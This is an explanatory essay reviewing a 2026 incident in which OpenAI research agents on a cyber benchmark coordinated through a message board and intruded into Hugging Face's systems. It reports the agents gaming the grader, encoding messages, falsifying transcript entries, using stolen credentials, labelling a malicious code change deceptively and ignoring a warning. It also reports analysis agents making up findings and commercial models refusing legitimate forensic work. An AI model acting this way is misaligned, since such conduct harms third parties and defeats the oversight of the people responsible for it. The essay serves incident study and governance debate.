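In the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and no person directed the attack.

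### Three weeks of warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices an agent doing this. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
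| 5 July | After Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, staff find that it has been compromised at administrator level. They take it offline and preserve its storage. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents work their way into Hugging Face's production systems until Hugging Face cuts them off. |
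| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its own agents' role. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that role publicly. |

The June alert came 14 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and 23 days before OpenAI learned that they had. The staff who responded to the alert had already found the message board. OpenAI reports that they advised letting the run continue, but it does not give their reasons. It says that in early July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It also says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

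According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible when credentials it had found matched two that Hugging Face had already cancelled during its own response. OpenAI's responders had found the Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and had asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Two other details from Hugging Face's investigation also matched, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account.

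For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not identify the model behind the attack. OpenAI had the model's name and the transcripts but didn't know there was a victim. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, observes that OpenAI's ability to monitor its agents is in doubt if it was fully unaware of what they were doing. The technical report, published a month later, raises somewhat more concern because some staff had known about part of what the agents were doing.

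### What Hugging Face reconstructed

On 27 July the company published a detailed account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The link blog skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces long extracts. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

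| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These add up to 17,613, the exact total given in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. Nearly 44% of the actions fell on Saturday, 11 July.

Hugging Face could not have produced this count from its own logs alone. The agents had taken over a code sandbox on another company's servers and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched the commands in them against its own platform's records of what those commands had done. Without the recovered logs, the company would presumably have had only its platform's records, which would have missed any action that never reached its systems. The 17,613 actions include only those it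 recovered, so the true number may be higher.

The logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that investigators found after decoding the messages. A company that had stopped at the plain search could have left the other three quarters active while believing it had cancelled every stolen credential.

Hugging Face used language models for the decoding and sorting. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable through their usual commercial service, but they refused much of the work because a request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen credentials in-house. Its July disclosure doesn't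 include an error rate for the model's analysis.

The company also found fault with its own monitoring. In its first disclosure, it credited the detection to software that had correlated signals from different systems. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security layers had produced signals during the attack, and nobody raised the severity of the alerts or put them together in time. Both accounts can be true, since the correlation that revealed the intrusion may have come late.

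### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can mislead because it leaves out agents that used the message board but never touched Hugging Face. The investigators pointed out this gap, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

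The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", which recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the larger set, on their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments. If they had stopped after two visits, they might have described a central participant as a project stage in their report.

The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files, and the rest included about 63,000 separate messages. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it, because many transcripts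 had lost parts when a sandbox reset. A sample of 100 leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty, but few audits of agents have any independent estimate of completeness.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps within the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An ordinary trace would have recorded a time for every tool call. In an incident where hundreds of agents passed information to one another, the order of events is often the only way to tell which agent learned what from which.

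Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was a small test. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors read a different copy of the record from the one the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference, and readers can't resolve it from the two reports.

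### Stealing answers or studying the grader

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat and says the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI also writes that the agents were looking for solutions. This explanation fits what the agents did, because the only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

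Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to work out the answers they needed. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, so more answers would have been of little use. The evidence for this is in the agents' messages and reasoning, which Hugging Face had little or no access to.

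The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. A developer could start by keeping solutions off the internet if the agents were looking for them, but removing impossible tasks would probably help more if the agents were trying to fool a grader because their tasks couldn't be done. Reasoning text can mislead, but here it came from many agents and matched what they told one another, so it is better evidence than one agent's account of one decision.

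### Analysts that nobody could fully check

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was three million, 1,300 of them would hold 3.9 billion tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 100 years of full-time work to read them. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could read all of that text once in about ten minutes.

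They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of sub-agents. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, worth about $400,000 in total, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check in six days.

The errors the investigators caught were serious. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review that account, it replied that the account might have made the behaviour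 sound too worrying.

The counts depended on how the investigators worded the question. Under narrow criteria, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. Reports should include the wording of the question with any percentage that an AI analyst produces.

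GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some. It would have been useful to check a sample of the transcripts with another company's model. That may have been hard to arrange, because OpenAI would have had to send its internal records to a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The investigators had trouble with safety filters too, until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without the filters for cyber work. Investigators without OpenAI's help would have had to run their own model, as Hugging Face did.

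Wijk and colleagues still think AI help was worthwhile, because they could not have finished the work in time without it. But they are less confident in their findings than they would be for an incident small enough to read by hand. The number of entries on the board is a plain count, so it deserves more trust than the findings about the agents' motives or the share of messages about each project, which depend on how a model interpreted the text.

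### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. Several other matters were out of bounds:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
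- whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach had gone
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The alert of 27 June falls inside the dates, but none of the seven questions covers how staff responded to it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the decision that might have prevented the whole incident. OpenAI did hire outside specialists, including the security company CrowdStrike, but to assist its lawyers.

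In forensic terms, the investigators had grey-box access, with some gaps. They could not query the research model that had driven the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

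OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. They report that it had not, except in cases marked in the text. This arrangement is sensible because readers who can't see the missing material still learn whether the investigators, who have seen it, think the omissions matter.

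METR took no payment apart from the credits. In a footnote, the authors say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected their judgment when they negotiated edits and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

### What outsiders found without permission

Two other groups learned a good deal without OpenAI's permission, because the agents had stored their working files on public websites. A threat-intelligence team reported in SC World's *Dead drops in public* that it had found two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The team listed 544 files and other objects there and retrieved 510. They cover eight hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, though they come from the period when the attack was escalating.

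Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* followed on 25 September. A team from the company Parse, Palisade Research and other groups wrote it using public information, and published their dataset for others to check. They report behaviour they describe as previously unknown, such as the agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face and searching its staff's Slack messages for information about their test.

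So outsiders can reconstruct part of a large incident, but in this case they were lucky that the agents happened to make the files public. If the agents had used only private channels, or had deleted the files before anybody copied them, these two reports might not exist. The public files also couldn't show what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

### Should an investigation be compulsory?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI gave them access on 29 July, eight days after it admitted its role and while its own investigation was still under way. It gave them more data when they said the first sets were incomplete. Their findings corrected the common account of the agents' motive and disclosed falsified records, which OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed.

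But every part of the arrangement depended on OpenAI's consent. Another company could refuse, or could agree to two days and never extend them. People who want compulsory investigations can cite the excluded questions, since a company is most likely to exclude those about its own decisions. Schneier, a security specialist, calls for a different remedy, legal accountability, when he asks why nobody is charging OpenAI with a crime. A prosecution might establish liability, but a company that expects one has a strong reason to say as little as possible.

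Air-accident investigators in many countries have legal powers to secure evidence and question witnesses, and their purpose is usually to find causes rather than assign blame. A similar body for AI incidents could choose its own dates and questions, copy the logs before the company filtered them, and let someone other than the company decide on disputed redactions. It also wouldn't have to worry about losing the next invitation if its report was critical, which is the pressure Wijk and colleagues describe.

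Compulsory investigation has drawbacks too. A company that expects investigators to seize its records may keep fewer of them, so the power to investigate would need to come with a duty to keep records. Staff may speak less freely with a lawyer in the room than OpenAI's nine researchers apparently did. A public body would also need people who can read such transcripts and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing for a single case. It might well take longer than eight days to arrive.

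A company could bring in outside researchers at once, as OpenAI did, while a public body kept the right to investigate later whatever the researchers had not been allowed to ask about. In this case, the public body would start with the decision of 27 June. noze noted in July that nobody had yet given independent forensic confirmation of Hugging Face's account. The METR and Redwood investigation filled part of that gap, but it couldn't examine some subjects, including the extent of the breach.

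### What each view would have changed

Nobody can run July again, so what follows is inference.

Better live telemetry would probably have helped Hugging Face more than it would have helped OpenAI. Hugging Face had signals from several layers on a Saturday and needed somebody to connect them within hours. OpenAI had two alerts before the attack, and its staff understood at least part of what the alerts meant. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

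Sealed records would have removed some of the doubt after the incident, though they would not have stopped anything. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the entries in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outside party every hour, Wijk and colleagues could have checked for alterations. To detect entries that were false from the start, OpenAI would have needed a second record, written independently and out of the agents' reach. That record might also have settled OpenAI's disagreement with the investigators.

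Records of delegated authority would have shown that agents were taking on work from other agents that had no right to assign it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that went back to a single coordinator. A gateway that logged calls without a valid delegation might have flagged this, but only if it had recognised the messages, which looked like ordinary requests to Artifactory about software packages. Giving each agent its own credential would have been a simpler improvement. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential, which must have made it harder to tell which agent had written what.

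Forensic readiness would mainly have saved time. The investigators might have had the material they received on the fifth day on the first if every action had been timestamped and there had been a tested way to export every transcript that mentioned the board. Having an open-weight model ready would have saved Hugging Face some hours. Readiness might also have included a secure way to rerun the research model. OpenAI had strong safety reasons to lock it away, but outsiders can't test any explanation of its behaviour by experiment while it stays locked away.

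Governance would probably have made the largest difference, because people had the relevant facts on 27 June and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule would probably have stopped the June run, but it might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI shut down the compromised system on 5 July, then restarted cyber evaluations two days later with a model that had already learned during training to use such message boards. A rule that requires a pause should also require staff to find out what the agents had been doing before anyone restarts them.
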